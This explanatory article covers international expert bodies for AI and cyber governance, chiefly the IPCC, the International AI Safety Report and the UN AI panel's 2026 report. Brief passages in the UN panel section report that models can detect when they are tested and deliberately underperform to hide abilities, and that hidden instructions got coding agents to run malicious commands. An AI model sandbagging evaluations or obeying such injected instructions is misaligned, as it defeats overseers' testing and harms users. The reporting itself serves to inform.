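# International technical expert bodies for governing cyberspace and AI

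## What is an international technical expert body?

An international technical expert body is a group of people whom governments or an international organisation choose for their scientific or technical knowledge and ask to assess, test, verify or recommend something. It has no power to make law. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess climate research for governments. The definition also covers groups that do very different work, such as the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, and the engineers who draft standards in the committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

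Governments that negotiate about cyber security and AI need such groups because people outside government hold most of the knowledge. Companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and run many of the networks that attackers break into. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) recommends an international scientific panel partly because companies with expensive laboratories know more about AI than everyone else. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) wrote in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* that leaders turn to specialists when they cannot tell what a choice will lead to, or sometimes when they have already chosen and want a justification or someone to blame if it goes wrong. He argued that expert advice does not take the politics out of a decision, since somebody still has to settle who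 gets what and what is given up for it.

### Forums, regulators and campaigners

Members of an international technical expert body speak for themselves, whereas delegates in a negotiating forum speak for their states and try to produce a text their governments can accept. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created one of each for AI: a scientific panel of 40 people "serving in their personal capacity" (the UN Panel), and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy and hear the panel's report. The Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on cyber security that began work in 2026, is a forum of states, even if their delegations include engineers.

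Some institutions involve both scientists and government delegates. IPCC scientists write the reports, but government delegates review the key summaries line by line. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that the delegates may only make changes that are consistent with the underlying scientific report.

An expert body differs from a regulator because it cannot make binding decisions. Both depend on expertise, and *The Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Boards on Climate Change* (2025) treats regulatory agencies and advisory bodies alike as institutions whose authority rests on technical knowledge. The United Nations states in its published answers about the UN Panel that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Some proposals would give bodies binding powers without calling them regulators. Scholefield,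 Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause the development of a model if its risks are unacceptable. That authority would make the institutes regulators, regardless of who staffed them.

Expert bodies are harder to distinguish from advocacy groups, which may also employ good scientists and cite the same papers. Having a goal doesn't disqualify a group either. The expert communities that Haas studied share values and a policy aim as well as beliefs about cause and effect, but he distinguishes them by their recognised expertise in the field and their shared standards for what counts as valid knowledge. An expert body also has a mandate to answer a question set by someone else, even if the answer is unwelcome. Scholefield and colleagues are a borderline case. They survey the literature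 carefully and report the objections, then recommend a treaty, and two of the three work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that exists to reduce the risks in question. That doesn't make the survey wrong, but a sceptical government could dismiss it more easily than a report it had commissioned itself.

### Four functions and the access they need

Most academic writing on this subject concerns committees that review existing research and give advice. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* (Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) defines such a committee as a group with relevant expertise that advises decision-makers, mainly on the basis of research evidence. This definition covers assessing risks and, more loosely, recommending standards. Testing systems and verifying claims are different work because they produce facts that nobody has published.

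A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing public research shows and how certain it is. By Ho and colleagues' count, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment from 14,000 papers, and they did not need any government to grant them access. The closest parallel for AI before the UN Panel was the International AI Safety Report, which the UK's AI institute published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. Assessments are weaker on subjects with little published research. Ho and colleagues found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that fundamental AI research had been moving into private companies, so an assessment may miss what those companies know but have not published.

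Testers need access to the AI system itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. It works with its foreign counterparts in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. How much access a tester needs depends on the question. Ho and colleagues think that people can develop evaluations and probe a model for dangerous behaviour through an API, the interface ordinary customers use to send it queries. To study a model's internal mechanism, a researcher needs its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Companies guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them has the product. A company can grant either kind of access by contract, without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues report that, according to the UK institute itself,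 evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Verification means that someone other than the claimant checks whether a factual claim or a promise is true, and the experts who do this may need a legal right to enter the sites they check. States gave the IAEA that right through comprehensive safeguards agreements, which 182 of them have signed, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The mildest form of verification that Ho and colleagues describe is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, go further. They check whether countries have adopted good rules and in some cases whether they enforce them. For AI, the most intrusive form would be inspection of large data centres. Agreement gets harder as verification becomes more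 intrusive, partly because states fear that inspectors will pass their secrets to rivals.

A standards committee needs engineers who know how the products work and somebody to adopt the standards they write, but it needs no right of entry. There is no shortage of AI standards. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted three from the main international standards organisations in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. It also found that the organisations had no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Any compulsion to follow a standard comes from outside the committee. For example, countries prohibit flights from places without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could restrict imports of AI in a similar way.

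### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A body can have all the access it needs and still produce work that nobody uses. The most influential explanation comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues, who studied how science informs decisions about water, farming, fisheries and the weather. Their paper *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) argues that information affects decisions only when its audiences find it credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. The best-known version of this claim is in the group's *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to health, with "quality" in place of credibility.

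Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a body's findings are technically sound. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, means that a finding bears on a choice the user faces and arrives while the user can still make it. Legitimacy means that states and publics accept the body's right to perform its role. For Cash and colleagues, it depends on whether people think the process is fair and whether it took their interests and circumstances into account.

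When one scientist advises one official, the only concern is relevance, meaning whether the scientist is answering the official's question. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, credibility also matters. The official usually cannot check the science, so decides whom to believe using proxies such as who took part and which organisation stands behind them. If there is a second official with other interests, legitimacy matters too, because the two officials can dispute who chose the scientists and who set the agenda. All three qualities are therefore judgements by an audience, and the same report can be credible to one government and not to another.

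Falling short on any one of these is enough to make the work fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had scientists' support, but its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. The early IPCC took great care over peer review, but participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were taking part.

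The usual ways of making an expert body more useful, credible or legitimate can weaken one of the other qualities. When officials help to frame the questions, the answers are more useful to them, but critics have grounds to say that politics has distorted the science. Isolating the scientists protects credibility, but they may then study things that don't bear on any decision. Isolation can also look like exclusion if it keeps out sceptics or whole regions. The style of the advice raises a similar problem. Groux and colleagues observe that decision-makers may see little use in advice that gives no direction, while a committee that prescribes too much may seem to intrude on their role and lose legitimacy. The IPCC tries to avoid both problems by being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", and the UN General Assembly wrote nearly the same words into the UN Panel's mandate.

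These qualities can sometimes be improved together. For example, including scientists from developing countries in an assessment dominated by northern institutions can add missing knowledge, lead to better questions and widen the sense of ownership.

The evidence for the framework consists mostly of comparative case studies. In south-west Nebraska, farmers, state managers, federal scientists and university researchers built groundwater models together from the 1970s on, with local go-betweens who kept the scientists' role distinct. Several water districts in Texas lacked those ties, and when they wanted to limit pumping by the late 1990s, they did not have the information to convince their constituents. Cases like these make the framework plausible. But Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for the balance, and they do not try to locate the thresholds, so the framework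 is probably better at explaining failures than at predicting them. The setting also matters, because a state accused of a cyberattack may not want the facts known, whereas Nebraska's farmers wanted to know how much water they had.

### Proposals for AI

In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sorted the international work that AI might require into four model institutions. They based each on older examples and acknowledged the weak points.

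- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate. It would have no mature science to shield it from politics, and broad membership might make consensus harder to reach. Smaller and less formal panels might keep up better.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance, on the lines of ICAO or the IAEA. Setting standards is slow, and the models that count as "frontier" change within a year. States would also need a reason to join.
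- A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. The trouble is spreading the benefits without spreading dangerous capabilities.
- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and compute (the processing power used to train or run models) in the manner of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Companies might refuse it access to their models, and it might pull safety researchers away from the places where those models are built.

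The Collaborative falls outside the definition used here because its purpose is to supply a technology. The scheme has no separate institution for testing. Ho and colleagues place audits and evaluations under compliance monitoring, and leave the development of new tests to the Safety Project. Governments have since taken a different approach, with national testing institutes that cooperate.

The High-level Advisory Body, 39 people whom the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023, recommended a lighter arrangement: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Much of its argument was about representation. It found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries belonged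 to none.

The terms of reference of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also raised the question of a new international agency, but the Advisory Body did not recommend one. It wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far" and that states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, because the IAEA monitors for weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas AI weapons are likely to be cheaper and easier to hide. It named developments that might change its view, including AI systems that nobody can contain or that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and warned that waiting for the threat to emerge before responding may be too late. These positions are in tension, because states would need years to negotiate an inspectorate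 and might have much less time once such a development occurred. In the meantime, the Advisory Body proposed that experts monitor the threat and that the scientific panel commission research on the question.

The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The table lists the main bodies active in late 2026, along with two forums for comparison. None has a mandate to inspect AI development or to determine who carried out a cyberattack.

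| Body | Function | Who appoints the experts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Assesses research on AI outside the military domain | The General Assembly, from a list that the Secretary-General recommends | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Assesses research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | The UK government chose the chair; participating governments and organisations nominate an advisory panel | None |
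| International Network | Develops and compares methods for testing AI models | Each government staffs its own institute | None |
| ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | Recommend standards for AI and information security | National standards bodies nominate them | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires a standard |
| International Telecommunication Union | Recommends standards for telecommunications, including security and AI | Member states and member companies send them | Voluntary, unless national law adopts a standard |
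| Global Mechanism (forum of states) | Discusses and negotiates the security of information and communications technologies | Governments choose their own delegates | Political commitments |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (forum of governments and others) | Discusses AI policy and receives the UN Panel's report | Governments and other participants choose their own representatives | None |

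## How does a scientific assessment reach findings that governments can use?

An expert body that reviews published research has to get a large number of scientists to agree on what the research shows, and then get governments to accept the result. Two models are in use. In the IPCC, governments agree on the outline of a report at the start and approve the wording of its summary at the end. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate advisers, but a chair and a team of writers make the final decisions about its content.

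### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, which meet as "the Panel" and elect a Bureau to run the work. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Each produces a volume, and a synthesis report then draws on all three.

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, a report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, who draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to go ahead and agrees the scope, schedule and budget. Governments argue even over the outline, which is little more than chapter titles and bullet points. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval*, which draws partly on her observation of Panel meetings between 2014 and 2022, that some governments have objected to terms as basic as "fossil fuel".

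Governments and observer organisations then have roughly three months to nominate authors, according to *Order of Scientific Assessment*. The Bureau of each working group chooses from the nominees and can add scientists whose publications it knows, so governments cannot appoint authors themselves. Each team should cover the range of scientific views and normally include at least two members from developing countries. In practice, a few countries still dominate the drafting of the summaries, which are the most widely read part. The political scientist Hannah Hughes found in *The Politics of Approval* that 14 countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied a third.

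IPCC authors write a first draft from the published literature and must point out competing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment. A second draft goes to experts and governments together, and each government sends a single combined set of comments. The authors reply in writing to every comment on both drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the replies (IPCC 2024). Each chapter has two to four review editors, who help keep the process honest and are not allowed to oversee material they wrote. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* counts about 2,000 expert reviewers and more than 140,000 comments for the fifth assessment.

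Governments then "accept" the chapters, which means they agree that the whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it line by line. They "approve" the summary for policymakers only after going through every line. A working group's volume can run to more than 1,000 pages and its summary to about 30, so ministers read the summary, which governments have negotiated.

The approval meeting usually lasts a week. Staff project the draft summary on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors sit on the podium and judge whether each change is consistent with the underlying chapter. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet with the authors at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails too, the delegates can record the disagreement in a footnote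 or in the minutes, or delete the passage. Once a chapter has been accepted, its authors may make substantive changes only to bring it into line with the approved summary.

### Calibrated confidence language

IPCC authors rate their main findings using a fixed vocabulary, so that the same word means the same thing in every chapter. One scale rates confidence, which depends mainly on how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. The other rates likelihood, the probability that something is true or will happen. "Likely" means at least about two chances in three, and "very likely" at least nine in ten. In 2007 the confidence scale also had numbers. "Very high confidence" meant nine chances in ten and "high confidence" eight in ten, according to a news story that van Houcke (2007) reposted on his blog.

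The ratings let a minister compare findings and see whether knowledge has improved since the last assessment. They also let scientists handle disagreement without a vote. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how authors who cannot agree write their uncertainty into the text instead of forcing a consensus, and may set out the alternative interpretations. However, a delegation with no grounds for disputing a finding can still ask for a lower rating. Hughes traces Saudi Arabia's interest in confidence levels to the first assessment in 1990.

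### One sentence in Brussels

The best-documented case is from April 2007, when the working group on impacts met in Brussels to approve its part of the fourth assessment. The draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes, above all warming, were affecting many natural systems "on all continents and in some oceans". *Taking the Heat out of Global Warming* (2007), published by the campaigning website DeSmogBlog, prints the draft next to the final text.

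The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), a daily-reporting service's record of the meeting, reports that China, supported by Saudi Arabia, asked to change "very high confidence" to "high confidence". France, Britain, the United States, Germany, Canada and others objected to changing a rating that the authors had assessed. The authors explained that several independent lines of evidence, each good enough for high confidence alone, pointed the same way, so confidence in the combined finding should be higher. A contact group failed to settle the dispute. Early on the last morning, China replied that scientists in its own delegation disagreed. The authors asked for a footnote giving their view if "very" was removed, and asked the meeting to record a formal protest. The United States then suggested dropping the rating and keeping the rest. Japan and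 the authors pressed again for the footnote, but the final text has neither rating nor footnote.

In the version that the IPCC (2007) published, the sentence begins "Observational evidence from all continents and most oceans shows". "Most oceans" replaced "some", and the statement of confidence disappeared. A few lines earlier, the same summary quotes the equivalent finding from 2001 with its rating of "high confidence", so a reader can see how sure the scientists were in 2001 but not in 2007. The 2007 rating is still attached to the sentence in the IPCC (2007) Technical Summary, and to a very similar finding at the head of the underlying IPCC (2007) chapter, but far fewer people read those.

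Joel Smith, one of the drafting authors, told a reporter that the dispute was "almost splitting hairs", and the two ratings did differ by only one chance in ten. The authors were upset because a government had challenged a standard method without showing that they had misapplied it. They called this unprecedented in the IPCC.

### The biodiversity panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) copies most of this design. Member governments set the rules in a plenary, help to define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. Experts write the reports and are responsible for the evidence. This arrangement guards against the fate of the earlier Global Biodiversity Assessment.

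IPBES differs from the IPCC mainly in speed. It takes about three years to complete an assessment, while the IPCC takes six or seven, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. IPBES is probably quicker because most of its assessments take a single subject, such as pollination, whereas the IPCC covers all of climate change each time. The process is still political despite the shorter cycle, and De Pryck cites research on both bodies that treats their approval sessions as negotiations.

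### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. According to Bommasani, 96 experts contributed to the full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN.

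More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was published in February 2026 and written by a team of over 30 people. Specialists commented on early drafts of the parts they knew. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate. There was no approval session. The advisory panel gave "technical feedback only", and the chair and writers had full discretion over the content. They made no policy recommendations.

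Bengio's team can also decide which subjects the report covers. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. After consultation, the team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. In the IPCC, governments would have had to agree to such a change at the scoping stage.

Because AI changes a lot in a year, the team also published two short Key Updates between the editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, a month later, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

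The executive summary of the 2026 edition conveys uncertainty and disagreement in ordinary prose, without the IPCC's ratings. For example, it describes three plausible courses to 2030: progress slows, continues at its current rate, or accelerates sharply if AI starts to speed up AI research. The team also used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could destroy humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is publicly sceptical of such warnings. A disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government.

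Fixed ratings like the IPCC's would make AI findings easier to compare, but for now some of them would give a false impression of precision. An IPCC rating depends on a large literature whose methods most specialists accept. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI. They also note that work on catastrophic AI risk mostly leaves uncertainty implicit, in narrative or in a set of scenarios. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail and estimate how probable each one is, but nobody can do that yet for a general-purpose AI system that people use for almost anything.

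### What approval buys

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the fourth assessment and so had "full ownership of its contents". Defenders expect that a government that has approved a sentence cannot then dispute it in the climate negotiations.

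Approving a report's summary makes it embarrassing for a government to reject the findings later, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. At that year's climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

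Governments do not share the ownership equally, either. Hughes examined attendance at the approval of five synthesis reports and found that 104 of the 177 participating countries typically sent one person, who cannot follow two contact groups at once. In the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions in the working groups' approval sessions. Small states can still use the process when they care enough. Three Caribbean countries made another 6% of the interventions, often in support of the authors.

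Bengio's team has no such leverage, because no government has agreed to its text, but no government can delay publication either. China is among the nominators for the 2026 edition, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not. If the process had depended on American approval, it might have stalled or required bargaining. The report came out on time, although the absence of the United States makes it easier for American officials to ignore the findings.

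### Does consensus understate risk?

Critics charge that a report which everyone must accept will end up too mild. There is a fair amount of evidence for this from the IPCC:

- Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times in one approval session of the sixth assessment to put "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions. The word restricts such a sentence to emissions that nobody captures.
- EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays a journalist's account that Finland wanted the latest synthesis summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not go in.
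- In 2014 a contact group spent three days on figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. It failed, and the meeting deleted four figures and the paragraphs that went with them. The authors published the figures in *Science* instead.
- Authors and Bureau members go through the government comments beforehand to find the sentences that might cross a "red line", and De Pryck thinks this may lead them to censor themselves. Changes of this kind would leave no trace in the record of a meeting.

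Scientists can also err towards caution even when governments do not intervene. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It said it had left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because the literature offered no agreed basis for estimating it. By 2021 the top of the IPCC's likely range for very high emissions was about a metre.

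But there is also evidence on the other side, some of it from the same week in Brussels. Germany persuaded the meeting to restore wording from the Technical Summary that recent warming was "strongly affecting" living systems on land, and the sentence kept its rating of "very high confidence". De Pryck finds that most government comments make the summaries clearer, even if some are political. Authors also have power, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if a statement were changed without their consent. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the fifth assessment's synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign and the delegates gave way. The IPCC's best-known error, which exaggerated a danger, was in a chapter that governments had accepted without going through it line by line. That chapter, in the 2007 volume on impacts, said Himalayan glaciers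 could disappear by 2035, a claim the IPCC withdrew in 2010.

These cases suggest that governments fight hardest over sentences that bear on who is to blame and who should pay, and that those sentences are the most likely to become vague or be deleted. Estimates of physical harm seem less affected. The complaint that approved summaries avoid awkward political questions is therefore stronger than the complaint that they understate the danger, though settling the matter would require measuring bias across many findings.

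If that is right, an approved assessment of AI might describe the risks in detail but leave out which companies or countries were creating them. Leaving the text to a chair avoids this, but governments may distrust the chair. Bengio also leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, so a government that thinks the risks are exaggerated could say that he was bound to find them. The problem with sea-level rise applies to either model, since both rely on existing research. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

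### The speed problem

The IPCC decided in September 2001 to continue with comprehensive assessments. For the fourth, it held scoping meetings and assembled author teams in 2003, and was due to finish in November 2007. A cycle of about six years is tolerable for climate change, where a finding from six years ago is usually still roughly right.

AI can change substantially while an assessment is being written. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models surpassed that figure within months. If task length tripled every year from half an hour, agents could manage tasks of nearly two working days by the end of a three-year IPBES assessment, and about nine weeks of full-time work by the end of a six-year IPCC assessment. This is an illustration,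 not a forecast, but a summary approved on either schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

Government approval takes a week, so it accounts for little of the delay. Nominations take three months, the two main reviews take eight weeks each, and governments get eight weeks to read the final draft of a synthesis report. With approval, these steps take about nine months. Most of the remaining time goes to planning, writing and waiting for research to appear. A body with a narrower subject could probably keep line-by-line approval and still report every year.

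Rushing the process would disadvantage the poorest governments. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied had not carried out a government review of any report in the third or fourth assessment, and Hughes suspects the true share is higher. Those countries had years to do it. If they had only a few weeks, more of them would skip the review, and the report would lose some of the legitimacy that government approval is meant to provide.

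Bengio's team also saves time by using research that journals have not yet reviewed. Bommasani explains that the team judges a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it sets out its methods and limitations. IPCC authors may also use unpublished work, but they have to justify doing so. This flexibility is hard to avoid in AI, where a paper can be out of date before a journal accepts it, but readers must then rely more on the writing team's judgement. The UN Panel is also due to report every year, with thematic briefs in between that get less scrutiny.

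Another option is to separate the fast work from the slow. Bommasani, who later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, thinks the AI Safety Report should stick to gathering evidence, and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should organise scientists to identify where they agree. He concedes that the conference relies heavily on AI industry funding, which would worry governments that want advice independent of the companies. De Pryck reports proposals for the IPCC to give more prominence to its Technical Summaries, which governments have had less chance to tone down, and to move the most controversial political questions to a separate process outside government control.

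## What can the UN's scientific panel on AI do?

The UN Panel can publish what its 40 members think the research on AI shows, and nobody at the UN has to approve the text. In that respect it is closer to the International AI Safety Report than to the IPCC. The General Assembly also created a yearly meeting where governments hear the Panel's findings, which gives it a guaranteed audience that the International AI Safety Report lacks.

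### The mandate

In resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must publish one summary report a year, and it can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs update the Assembly and hear states' views up to twice a year.

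The General Assembly told the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and gave it no power to make rules. The panel works from existing research and does not test models itself. It has no right to information, so it cannot demand to see results that a company keeps secret.

The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups take part, and the panel presents its annual report. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The Dialogue makes no binding decisions, but the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. The results will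 feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that states adopted in 2024. The panel's findings could therefore reach a text that governments negotiate, although the co-chairs or the governments could drop them before then.

### Choosing 40 people from 2,600

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, it received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people based on expertise, range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. The General Assembly appointed the 40 for three years on 12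 February 2026, by 117 votes to two (South Centre, 2026). The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

Because of the limit on nationality, the members come from 37 countries, and eight members are from Africa. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Together they hold 15% of the seats, less than half the share that the three leading countries had among the drafters of the IPCC's recent summaries. This spread of nationalities should help the panel's legitimacy with developing countries. It may also leave the panel with less expertise, since American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the panel counts for 2025. The loss may be smaller than those figures suggest, because the limit applies regardless of where people work. A Kenyan at a Californian university, for example, would count as Kenyan.

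At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs. One is Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The other is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. As with the Dialogue, one co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

### A report in three months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had a July deadline and produced its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The IPCC's two main reviews alone take longer. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after the report.

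The members had full discretion over the report's content. They describe it as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. They give no confidence ratings for their findings and do not record which members disagreed or about what.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* shows signs of haste. Its executive summary states that automated chemistry laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster. In the body of the report, the tenfold increase is in data throughput, and more data may not mean more materials. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body gives a figure of roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares with 1940. An IPCC approval session would probably have caught both mistakes. They matter because many readers will see only the summary, which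 the report's web page offers in all six UN languages. The full text is available there only in English and French.

### What the panel found

The panel released the report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It sets out its findings in seven domains:

- In AI science, systems that produce text are giving way to agents, which plan and act with little supervision. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Methods of testing have not kept up.
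- In science, health, education and farming, tools built for a single task have produced measurable benefits, provided that people were ready to use them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better at maths practice than those without AI, but underperformed when researchers tested them later. A version that gave guided hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later harm.
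- Economic gains could be large, but they depend on investment in skills, data and new ways of working, and it is unclear who will receive them. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. Danish data show almost no effect.
- On security, agents are targets as well as tools. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, by hiding instructions in material that the agents read. This domain also covers AI's growing use of energy and water.
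- On human rights and democracy, the panel worries about persuasion. Extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as well as true ones do. The panel wants governments to look at how companies design these systems, and not only at individual pieces of content.
- On culture and child safety, AI works badly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Offenders are also using AI to make sexual images of children.
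- On governance, there are more than 40 types of instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but hardly anyone measures whether they work.

### The evidence dilemma

The panel adopts the International AI Safety Report's concept of an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts and the panel mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less informative. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or the questions may be too easy for the score to mean much. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a model might hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. The panel suggests more realistic tests, monitoring of systems after release, and methods for looking inside models. One such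 method uses a second program to judge from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest. To check that method on a closed model, outsiders would need much deeper access than companies usually give them.

The panel also lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It does not know whether gains in single tasks will add up to economy-wide growth, or how labour markets will change. The forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages collapse. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel cannot tell how much this increases the danger from non-state groups. It also lacks standard measurements of AI's environmental impact, a full account of the AI supply chain, and an explanation of how effects on individuals add up to effects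 on society.

The remaining gap, on the effectiveness of governance instruments, is probably the most awkward for the Dialogue. Governments that go there to compare their AI rules will learn from the panel that there is little evidence about which ones work.

### No military matters

Diplomats widened the exclusion of military AI during the negotiations. In the UN General Assembly's draft of June 2025, the exclusion applied only to the resolution itself, which did not "touch" the military development or use of AI. By the July draft, diplomats had extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that version.

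The panel does not assess military uses of AI, or lethal autonomous weapons. It also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where it concerns the military domain. For example, the panel can assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but apparently not whether it would help an army do so.

The line between civilian and military uses is hard to draw in cyber security, where attackers and defenders use the same abilities. The panel devotes a long case study to Anthropic's Mythos model and other advanced models that find software flaws. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A military cyber unit could use such a flaw as easily as a criminal could, but a study of how armed forces use these models would presumably fall outside the panel's mandate.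 The panel warns that competition between countries could lead to a race to the bottom on safety, but it cannot examine the military part of that competition, which governments may be least willing to give up.

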